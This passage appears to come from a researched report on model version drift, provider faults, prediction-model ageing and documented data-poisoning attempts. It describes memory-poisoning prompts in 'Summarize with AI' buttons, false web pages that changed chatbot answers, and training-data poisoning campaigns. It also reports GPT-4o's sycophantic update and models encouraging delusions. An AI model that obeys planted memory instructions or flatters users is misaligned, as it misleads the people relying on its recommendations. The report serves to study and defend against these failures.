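Some model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. OpenAI describes "gpt-5-chat-latest" as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared tests run under this name in mid-August and early October 2025. In both tests, another language model played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania. Both used the same 14 opening messages, and each conversation lasted 20 turns.

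In August, the model flattered the user, encouraged delusions or did other harmful things about ten times as much as it pushed back, calmed the user or suggested getting help. In October, the helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful by a similar factor. These figures come from GPT-5's grades. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, also found more helpful than harmful behaviour, but by a smaller ratio of about 2.6 to 1. The balance for an older model, GPT-4o, hardly changed between the two dates, which suggests that the test did not cause the reversal.

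Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is of little use if the deployed model can differ greatly from the tested one the next day. Their result supports this for model names that are meant to point to different versions over time, but they did not test whether a pinned version changes, and they had only 14 conversations from each date. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that neither this study nor the comparison of GPT-4 versions reports the smallest change it could have detected.

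A customer can choose a pinned version only if the provider offers one and explains how its names work. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored the public documents, terms and programming interfaces of nine companies that make models. They used 29 questions on matters such as version names, changelogs and retirement dates. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Some of the results were:

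| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Publishes measurements of its models' safety | 7 |
| Documents pinned versions | 5 |
| Lists which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Lets outsiders match the model they are using to its safety evaluation | 0 |
| Has terms that leave benchmarking unrestricted | 3 |

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases that the company documented publicly. Abraham and Bucknall found that changelogs generally covered new models and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models.

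The zero in the table means that customers have to rely on the provider to tell them what they are using. A response may include a dated version name, but the provider supplies it, and no public evidence proves that the weights, instructions and filters match those in the published evaluation. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, uses general names and does not specify which dated version produced the results.

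Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host models, on a shorter list of four questions. Six scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Only Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Hosts can lower the precision to reduce computation, which may affect a model's answers. Another host, Replicate, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. This suggests other companies could make their versions easier to verify.

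The scores measure what companies disclose, not how often their models change, so a company could score badly without ever altering a model. One researcher assigned all the scores, though the other then checked the evidence for them.

Companies' terms may discourage customers and researchers from checking for themselves. Cohere, which scored almost as high as OpenAI, explicitly prohibits benchmarking. Five other companies forbid uses that compete with them, and Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could extend to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. A distributor that tests supplier scores is not building a rival model, so a clause against competing uses is probably less of a risk to it than an explicit ban on benchmarking.

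### Faults that providers have acknowledged

Outside monitoring cannot show why a model changed, so the causes come from providers' own accounts. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company withdrew it after a week of complaints. Users noticed this fault because it was so obvious, and they would probably have complained less about a model that slightly overrated every supplier.

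The version of xAI's Grok on the social network X had three incidents in one year that involved its system prompt, the standing instructions a provider adds to each request. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. An insider at a provider can therefore change a model's answers for many users without altering its training data or weights.

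Faults in the computers that run a model can also go unnoticed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs took weeks to detect and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. With a fault like this, most requests would still get a normal answer, so a customer who repeated a failed request would often see nothing wrong.

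Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three further problems in spring 2026 that affected the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, and two related products. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the assistant did before answering, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. It announced this change inside the product and reversed it on 7 April after users complained.

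The second problem was a bug introduced on 26 March. The assistant was supposed to discard its old reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning at every later step of the session, so it no longer had the reasons for its earlier decisions and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. The third problem began on 16 April, when the company added an instruction to keep answers short. It later found that this kind of instruction lowered the quality of the work by 3% on one evaluation, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

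Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three problems affected different users at different times, so the decline looked general and inconsistent. The company's tests had not caught the bug, partly because two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Several weeks of testing had also found no harm from the instruction about length, and only a broader set of evaluations showed the 3% drop.

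InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had begun to do less research before editing code. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in this analysis, though the reported symptoms largely match. Laurenzo could do the analysis only because the session records still existed. A company that keeps only the final supplier scores would have much less to examine.

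According to Anthropic, the programming interface was unaffected throughout. Monitoring the model through that interface would therefore not have detected the problems, and pinning a model version would not have prevented them, because they arose in the product built around the model. The distributor could have the same problem if it bought a finished purchasing assistant whose vendor controlled the instructions and how much the model reasoned.

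The amount of reasoning a model does can also determine whether a fault shows. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and tested it on unrelated questions. With reasoning switched off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful training examples rose, but with reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice until that share reached 90%. If large hosted models behave the same way, a provider that reduces reasoning to save time could expose previously hidden effects of bad training data.

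## Vendor prediction models as conditions change: field studies and company losses

A hosted model can also become less useful even if nobody has altered it, because the cases it is used on have changed. The longest records of this come from models that score, forecast or rank, which hospitals, lenders and advertisers used well before language models became common. These models are far simpler than language models, and the outcome often becomes known later, such as whether the patient fell ill or the borrower repaid.

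### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this first version was a regression formula with fixed coefficients.

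Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, covering 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. According to the NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, 2,552 of these involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, so only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

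The Epic Sepsis Model had an AUC of 0.63, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News). AUC is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

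The test did not compare the model's accuracy at different times, so this gap is not evidence of drift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis, since Epic had identified cases from billing codes. Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that did not test the model when it was installed could later mistake a poor initial fit for drift.

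### Sepsis alerts during Covid

The first Covid wave changed the sepsis model's inputs within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems before and after their first Covid case. They applied the same threshold at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | 3 weeks before the first case | 3 weeks after | 5 weeks after |
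|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with an alert to about 14%. The rest of the rise to 21% came from additional alerts.

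The change in patients was data drift, but it may not have made the model less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts can overload staff, and many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial infections, so that response might not suit Covid patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first Covid patient because nurses reported getting too many. A buyer might not notice a less obvious change, such as a supplier's score slipping by a few points.

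### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The table shows the new version's results with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

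| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Visits without sepsis that caused no alert | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of the sepsis model performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. All four health systems had retrained the new version on local data, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from retraining and how much from a better design.

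The same threshold would not work at every site. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth's model raised the fewest false alarms, but a smaller share of its flagged visits involved sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. The late-delivery alarm showed the same base-rate effect.

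The new version still produced many false alarms. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The results also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which the patient met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for these patients.

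The researchers collected their data immediately after each site installed the new version, so the results do not show how its accuracy changes over time. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the antibiotics and cultures that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

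### How models age

To measure ageing, researchers have to test the same model at different times after training. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) did this with historical data in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets to predict the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 airports and the next day's closing prices of 11 stocks. On each dataset, they tried four common types of model, from linear regression to a small neural network.

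They trained each model on one year of data, as if a company were about to start using it, and then tested it on data from a later period. They repeated this thousands of times with random start dates and delays, and calculated the relative error:

relative error = (mean squared error on the later data) ÷ (mean squared error at the time of training)

A relative error of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes, and the models predicted well at first. Even so, they found that the models' quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

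On one dataset, the neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated quickly, while linear regression stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error changed little but the errors became more variable, so an average would have hidden the problem. Some models' errors rose and fell each year, so a company that checked such a model only on the anniversary of its training could miss months of poor predictions.

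The 91% figure does not mean that nine in ten business models fail. Vela and colleagues do not specify how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded, and 26 of the 32 datasets concerned flight delays or share prices. Nobody retrained the models during the tests, though a vendor might have.

The researchers regard ageing as distinct from drift, partly because some models performed well on changing data while others failed on data that looked stable. But concept drift can occur without a visible change in the inputs, so it may still have caused those failures.

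### Unity's bad data from a large customer

Field studies of accuracy rarely report the financial cost of a failure. Company reports sometimes do, and they can establish that a particular kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, but not how often. A listed company has to explain a loss that affects its results, while a vendor that catches bad data early has little reason to announce it.

Unity makes software for building video games and also sells advertising inside games. Its tool Audience Pinpointer uses machine learning to decide how much to bid for each chance to show an ad. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello told investors that the advertising business had been hurt because a fault in the platform made Audience Pinpointer less accurate and because the company lost the value of some of its training data, partly through "ingesting bad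 data from a large customer".

Unity did not describe the bad data, name the customer or suggest an attack, so this looks like faulty data rather than poisoning. It also did not fully explain how the bad data reduced revenue. Probably, models trained on the data misjudged which players would respond to an ad, so advertisers got less for their money and moved some of their spending elsewhere.

Unity's account of its recovery fits this explanation. The company had to rebuild the data, then train and improve the models, and then wait for customers to increase their spending again. Work on the two problems also delayed new advertising features that Unity had expected to bring in revenue.

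Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million in 2022, roughly 8% of the revenue it then expected for the year. It assigned about 60% of this to the second quarter, 30% to the third and 10% to the fourth. These shares add up to 100%, so the estimate apparently excludes revenue already lost in February and March. The company had been aiming for annual growth of up to 36% but now forecast 22% to 28%.

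The $110 million covers the platform fault, the bad data and the delayed features together. Unity gave no separate figure for the bad data, which could have caused most of the damage or a small part of it. Revenue grew 9% in the second quarter (Unity, 2022) and 13% in the third (Unity, 2022), but these figures can't be used to determine the bad data's share because they include the rest of the company's business and reflect the state of the economy as well as the repair.

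The estimate also includes only Unity's own losses. Advertisers that paid for badly targeted ads may have lost money too, even if their own records were sound. When customers' data is pooled for training, one large customer's bad records can make up a substantial share of it. Riccitiello said that Unity had "built more for growth and less for resiliency" and was now installing systems to monitor its data and recover from problems faster.

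### Upstart's cautious lending model

A model that adapts quickly to new data avoids some of the ageing that Vela and colleagues measured, but it can also adapt to random variation as if it were a real change. Upstart's lending platform uses models to assess applicants and set interest rates, while banks, credit unions and investors provide most of the money. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

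Upstart's index of economic risk had risen modestly in July and August. In response, its models approved fewer people, charged higher interest and offered some borrowers smaller loans. Upstart still arranged about 428,000 loans because applications had risen by more than 30%. At the previous quarter's ratio of loans to applications, it would have arranged about 497,000. Fee revenue was about $16 million, or 6%, below the company's expectations.

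Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, called the models' caution "pretty much the dominant driver" of the change. But some of the missing loans may have had other causes, since Upstart's marketing had attracted applicants who were less likely to qualify and competition for the borrowers with the best credit was strong.

Girouard also said that the model was "maybe overreacting". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, explained that Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the economy, so their repayments vary by chance, and the model had partly reacted to this noise. Gu expected a new calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly variation in the share of applications that become loans.

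Upstart (2025) nevertheless defended the result in its press release, describing its platform as "performing exactly as designed", and Girouard told investors that a cautious spell was "a feature, not a bug". An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* found the explanation confusing and at odds with the overall market.

Upstart cited strong repayments as evidence that its models work. Repayments would also look strong if the model had been too strict, because rejected applicants leave no repayment records. The risk index soon fell again, which makes an overreaction plausible but does not prove that the rejected applicants would have repaid.

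Banks that rely on the platform have even less information. A bank would see fewer loans whether borrowers had become riskier or the model had misread the data. Upstart also expected the effect to continue into the fourth quarter, after the warning signs had begun to fade, because the models lag the index.

### Zillow's forecasts and its managers' decisions

Zillow, a property website, used its own prediction model, so it could examine and overrule it. From 2018, its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold houses. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce (Zillow, 2021). It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast further losses of $240 million to $265 million.

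Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the failure of its home buying business on "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company found it too hard to predict prices six months or more ahead, and the business needed too much capital. Many people would call the forecasting problem concept drift, since a pricing model trained on one housing market had to work in another. The announcement also mentioned limits on how many houses Zillow could renovate and resell. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold only 3,032.

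Investors who sued the company offered another explanation. A district court summarised their complaint in an order that Zillow (2026) reproduced in its appeal to the US Supreme Court. According to the complaint, Zillow started a programme called "Project Ketchup" to catch up with competitors, under which managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's prices. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then did less work for it, and unsold houses accumulated.

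The court repeated these claims without deciding whether they were true. But Zillow argued on appeal that it had first disclosed the manual price increases on 9 and 17 November 2021, so it apparently accepts that it made them. The average size of the increases is unknown, which makes it hard to tell how much they contributed to the loss.

The write-down equals about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter. The court order cites a plan to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, and 7% of $400,000 is $28,000. By this rough calculation, if managers had added the full 7% to every offer, the increases could explain most of the write-down without any error in the forecasts. But 7% was the alleged maximum, and some of the increases may have corrected offers that were too low.

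The forecasts probably also contributed to the losses. The appeals court quoted Zillow's admission that the algorithm's error rate was "far more volatile" than expected. The two explanations reinforce each other, because houses that wait longer for renovation need forecasts further into the future, and a company that buys twice as many houses loses twice as much from the same average error. The case is therefore better evidence that management decisions can multiply losses from forecasting errors than that drift alone can destroy a business.

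Zillow denied fraud, and its lawyers described Zillow Offers as a disclosed business risk that "simply did not work out" (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). After the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, the company agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The settlement still needs a court's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves it, no jury will decide how much of the loss came from the forecasts and how much from the managers, which a trial might have clarified.

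## Recorded poisoning attempts and surveys of organisations

Unity never suggested that its customer had sent bad data on purpose. To document deliberate poisoning, someone has to find the corrupted data and show that it changed an output and that a person or program made a worse decision as a result. Public sources describe many attempts and some changed outputs, but very few worse decisions. They seem to contain no confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a company's own fine-tuning data. In one large survey, however, about a quarter of organisations reported data poisoning within a single year.

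### Promotional notes for assistant memory

Some companies' websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft's security researchers found that some of these prompts also include an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source or as the leading platform in its field. If the assistant saves this as a note, it may favour the company in later conversations, as assistants often did in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments.

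The researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising copy. A company needs little technical skill to try this, because it can make such buttons with free software advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

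In Microsoft's demonstration with a fictional website, an assistant saved the site as a trusted source, which shows that the method can work. But the study counts prompts and does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved a note or how many recommendations changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The count may also be too low, because it excludes buttons on web pages whose links never appeared in the emails.

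Microsoft's study opens with a hypothetical finance chief who clicks a cloud supplier's button and, weeks later, asks an assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant recommends that supplier, and the finance chief commits millions to it. Microsoft adds that this "isn't a thought experiment", but its evidence consists of attempts and includes no example of a company that signed a contract because of one.

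The OECD's AI incident monitor nevertheless treats the harm as real. The AI-written entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* classes the study as an incident because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. It also gives the number of companies as more than 50 instead of 31, apparently using the number of prompts by mistake. Counting the entries in such a database would therefore not show how often poisoning has done damage.

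Birch, the valve supplier, could put a button like this on its catalogue pages. If a buyer used it, the distributor's assistant might later favour Birch even though every document in the distributor's store was genuine.

### False web pages that changed AI answers

In other cases, the AI system's output did change. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The page put the journalist first and cited a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim.

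The chatbots probably found the page by searching the web, not through poisoned training data as the title suggests, because providers do not normally retrain a model within a day. The subject also made the test easy, since presumably no other pages about it existed to contradict the false one.

In June 2026, Search Assist, an AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, repeated a false story that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Members of r/poisonai, a group on the discussion site Reddit, had invented the story. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Search Assist presented the deaths as fact, citing a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the answer.

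Nobody had tried to make the story of Trump's death believable. One post quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) gave Vance's age as 205, and Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because its content was clearly satire. Many genuine reports could have shown that Trump was alive, but they did not protect Search Assist from the false story. If a buyer asks an assistant with web search about a small valve manufacturer, far fewer pages might be available to contradict a false claim.

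The answer cited web pages, so retrieval is again the likely route. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) leaves this open by referring to "poisoned training or input data". The route determines whether deleting the page is enough to repair the system. The OECD entry adds that a news channel spread the false claim. None of these accounts describes a business decision based on it.

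### Poisoned malware samples

Antivirus companies dealt with poisoned data long before businesses used language models. They share suspicious files, partly through VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products and passes the results to security companies. As in a pooled vendor model, a false record from one source can affect the customers of many firms.

*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) described two series of planted files that Microsoft had investigated. In March and April, someone inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware into about 300 harmless files, then submitted them to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. Many companies passed the files on and wrote detection rules for them. One of Microsoft's rules then flagged clean code, and a partner that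 copied a rule had a false alarm.

From late April, the sender followed with about 2,000 junk files, apparently to look for weaknesses in the rules, and almost caused another false alarm. Two crafted files ended up in a set that the testing firm AV-Test used to evaluate antivirus products. Batchelder and Jia feared that the sender was learning how to make these products block a chosen victim's legitimate software. They searched three months of records for such an attack and found six suspicious events but "nothing conclusive".

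The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab (2015) says it was among the victims of a similar attack in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false alarms. Antivirus companies discussed the attack at a private meeting in October 2013. According to Kaspersky Lab, who was responsible was still unclear two years later.

By then, two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab itself of such attacks in a Reuters report, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015). They alleged that the company's engineers had added malicious code to copies of common software and sent the copies to VirusTotal. Rivals' products would then flag the copies and, if the two were similar enough, the genuine software as well. They said that some products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. If that is true, the attacks harmed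 decisions made by software. Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false".

The company does acknowledge a 2010 experiment in which it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal and then published what it had done. It wanted to show that antivirus products were blocking files only because other products did. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), citing the Reuters story, reports that as many as 14 companies declared ten harmless files dangerous within a week and a half.

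A competitor, Dr.Web, ran a similar test by sending slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory. Seven antivirus products flagged them at first, and half of the products did so a week later. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had never flagged the files and that it was not clear that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone.

These tests show how easily a false label could spread. The accounts from Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab make it very likely that someone exploited this, but they don't establish who. The two companies' accounts are stronger evidence than the Microsoft study of promotional prompts because they describe real false alarms, in which the planted data changed what products did.

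A later VirusTotal case is less clear. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks files and demands payment. Someone had used a tool to turn one file into many variants and submitted them within a short time. Some variants could not run, but security tools still assigned them to the same family. AVID classes this as poisoning, but its entry gives no motive and no evidence that a detection model became less accurate.

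The false alarms in the 2013 attacks came from detection rules, not from a trained model. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) adapts the idea to machine learning by adding a small malicious file to harmless Android apps so that antivirus products label the apps as malware. A detector trained on those labels then learns the mistake.

### Attacks on training data

The Poison Fountain project, which began in January 2026, openly aims to damage language models. Landymore (2026) explains in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it supplies website owners with links to computer code containing logic errors and other bugs. The owners hide the links in their pages, where programs that collect training text for AI companies may follow them. An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

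When Landymore wrote about the project, nobody knew how many websites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter out the code. The campaign is therefore evidence of intent to poison models, and of an attempt if any crawler collected the files, but it does not show that any model's output changed.

A few hundred of Poison Fountain's files would probably not be enough, even though Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their backdoor. The files have no common trigger. They contain various bugs and are vastly outnumbered by working code, which makes them more like scattered mistakes.

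If the campaign did work, the damage would reach customers through a provider's general model. An attack on a customer's own fine-tuning file would be much more targeted, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no publicly confirmed example. Warnings to businesses rely on laboratory work instead. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), for example, uses the 250-document result to explain why companies should worry.

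### What organisations report

IO, a company formerly called ISMS.online, sells software for managing compliance with security standards. It commissioned the survey behind the claim that about a quarter of organisations have experienced poisoning, which Muncaster (2025) presents in *The state of information security report 2025*. The research firm Censuswide polled 2,000 people who work in information security in the UK and 1,001 in the US. It asked which types of security incident, if any, their business had experienced in the past 12 months. The answers included:

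| Type of incident | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Data breach | 31% |
| Phishing | 30% |
| Malware infection | 29% |
| Cloud breach | 27% |
| AI data poisoning | 26% |
| Social engineering | 21% |
| Deepfakes | 20% |
| Ransomware | 19% |

The press release from IO (2025) states that 26% of organisations "have fallen victim" to poisoning and describes hackers who corrupt training data, plant backdoors and sabotage performance. But the survey question, as Muncaster prints it, does not define poisoning this way, and it does not cover how the business found out or what the damage was. A respondent could have ticked the box because of a blocked attempt or a suspicious file.

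Other answers in the survey also give reason for caution. Some 71% of respondents said their business had been fined for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules in the past year. If that share applied to the 2,000 UK respondents, their employers would have received more than 1,400 fines, unless some respondents worked for the same company. That is hard to reconcile with the small number of such fines that regulators announce.

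Only 20% of IO's respondents said that their business had lost no data in the past year. The *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* (DSIT and Home Office, 2025), an official UK survey, found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack of any kind in 12 months. Part of the gap could be because IO polled security staff, who are more common at large companies, and large companies may be more attractive targets. IO's figures should not be applied to businesses in general.

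Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that people had considered such attacks more theoretical than widespread, and reports that 86% of IO's respondents felt prepared to defend against them. Their confidence may be misplaced. Mascellino's (2026) *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* reports that 71% of organisations in a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, had never practised responding to an AI incident.

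Earlier research focused more on practitioners' fears. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and found that they lacked the tools to protect their models or to detect and respond to attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners to rate several kinds of attack. Poisoning received the highest average score, 2.37, ahead of 1.99 for evasion (altering an input to fool a finished model) and 1.76 for backdoors. The difference between poisoning and evasion was only just statistically significant. These scores reflect how seriously people take a threat, so they cannot confirm IO's rate.

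### Why the surveys and the confirmed cases disagree

About 780 of IO's respondents reported poisoning, but no attack on a company's own fine-tuning data has been publicly confirmed. Either many companies found poisoning and did not disclose it, or many respondents were mistaken or meant something else by "poisoning". Undetected attacks cannot explain the gap, because respondents could report only attacks they believed they had detected.

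Organisations may keep poisoning incidents quiet. If the distributor discovered that a contractor had lowered Alder's scores, it could correct the file, fine-tune a new model and end the contract without telling anyone. Even the antivirus firms discussed their attack in private. Staff may also see problems that never reach management. In a survey of 400 professionals by the security company DNSFilter, IT managers were far more worried about unreported incidents than executives were (Lagonsin, 2026, *Executives & staff split on AI cyber risk at DNSFilter*).

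Poisoning is also easier to conceal than ransomware, which can stop a company's operations. Still, if hundreds of businesses had found corrupted training data, some of the cases would probably have reached a court, a journalist or a security company's published research. Companies' silence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Loose definitions probably account for much of the 26% figure. People use "data poisoning" for corrupted training files, false web pages and planted notes, and sometimes for ordinary marketing. Robbie Ford, a researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective. If respondents counted every false page that an assistant repeated, the figure would be easier to believe, but it would provide little evidence about training data.

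Both companies also have a commercial interest in alarming findings. IO sells compliance software, and Microsoft sells some of the security products that it recommends for finding promotional prompts. This does not make their data false, but Microsoft's findings are easier to check because it published examples of the prompts, whereas IO published only what respondents said.

Even if 99 out of every 100 respondents who reported poisoning were wrong, about eight would still be right. Other companies may have been poisoned without noticing. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* covers attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on AI systems, but it suggests that many companies have limited knowledge of their own incidents.

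Companies that rent their models may know even less. In a survey published in 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The regulators attributed this largely to the use of third-party models. A low number of confirmed poisoning cases is therefore less reassuring, because many companies may be unable to recognise one.

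The rate of poisoning is therefore unknown, and neither 26% nor zero is a reasonable estimate. The recorded cases are better evidence of how attackers get in. In almost all of them, the attackers used something open to outsiders, such as a web page, a link or a service that accepts files from anyone. For the distributor, an attack through a promotional button or a forged customer letter would be closer to these cases than one by a bribed contractor who edits the fine-tuning file.

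## Experiments on how people act on skewed AI output

The distributor loses money from a forged letter or a swapped date only when somebody acts on the score it distorts. Researchers can learn little about this step from company losses, because outsiders rarely know what staff would have decided without the AI system. In an experiment, researchers choose which advice is wrong and can measure how people respond. They often test for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Estimates of its size differ widely, partly because mistakes are much easier to notice in some experiments than in others.

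### Developers with a poisoned coding assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) tested how programmers respond to a model that has actually been poisoned. The researchers first surveyed 238 people, most of them computer science students with some paid programming experience. Of these, 95% had used an AI coding tool. About half always or often trusted tools that complete a line of code, but only 12% had that much trust in tools that write whole passages. Only three people gave security as a reason for trusting or distrusting the tools, and 92% of those who answered a later question had not heard of poisoning attacks.

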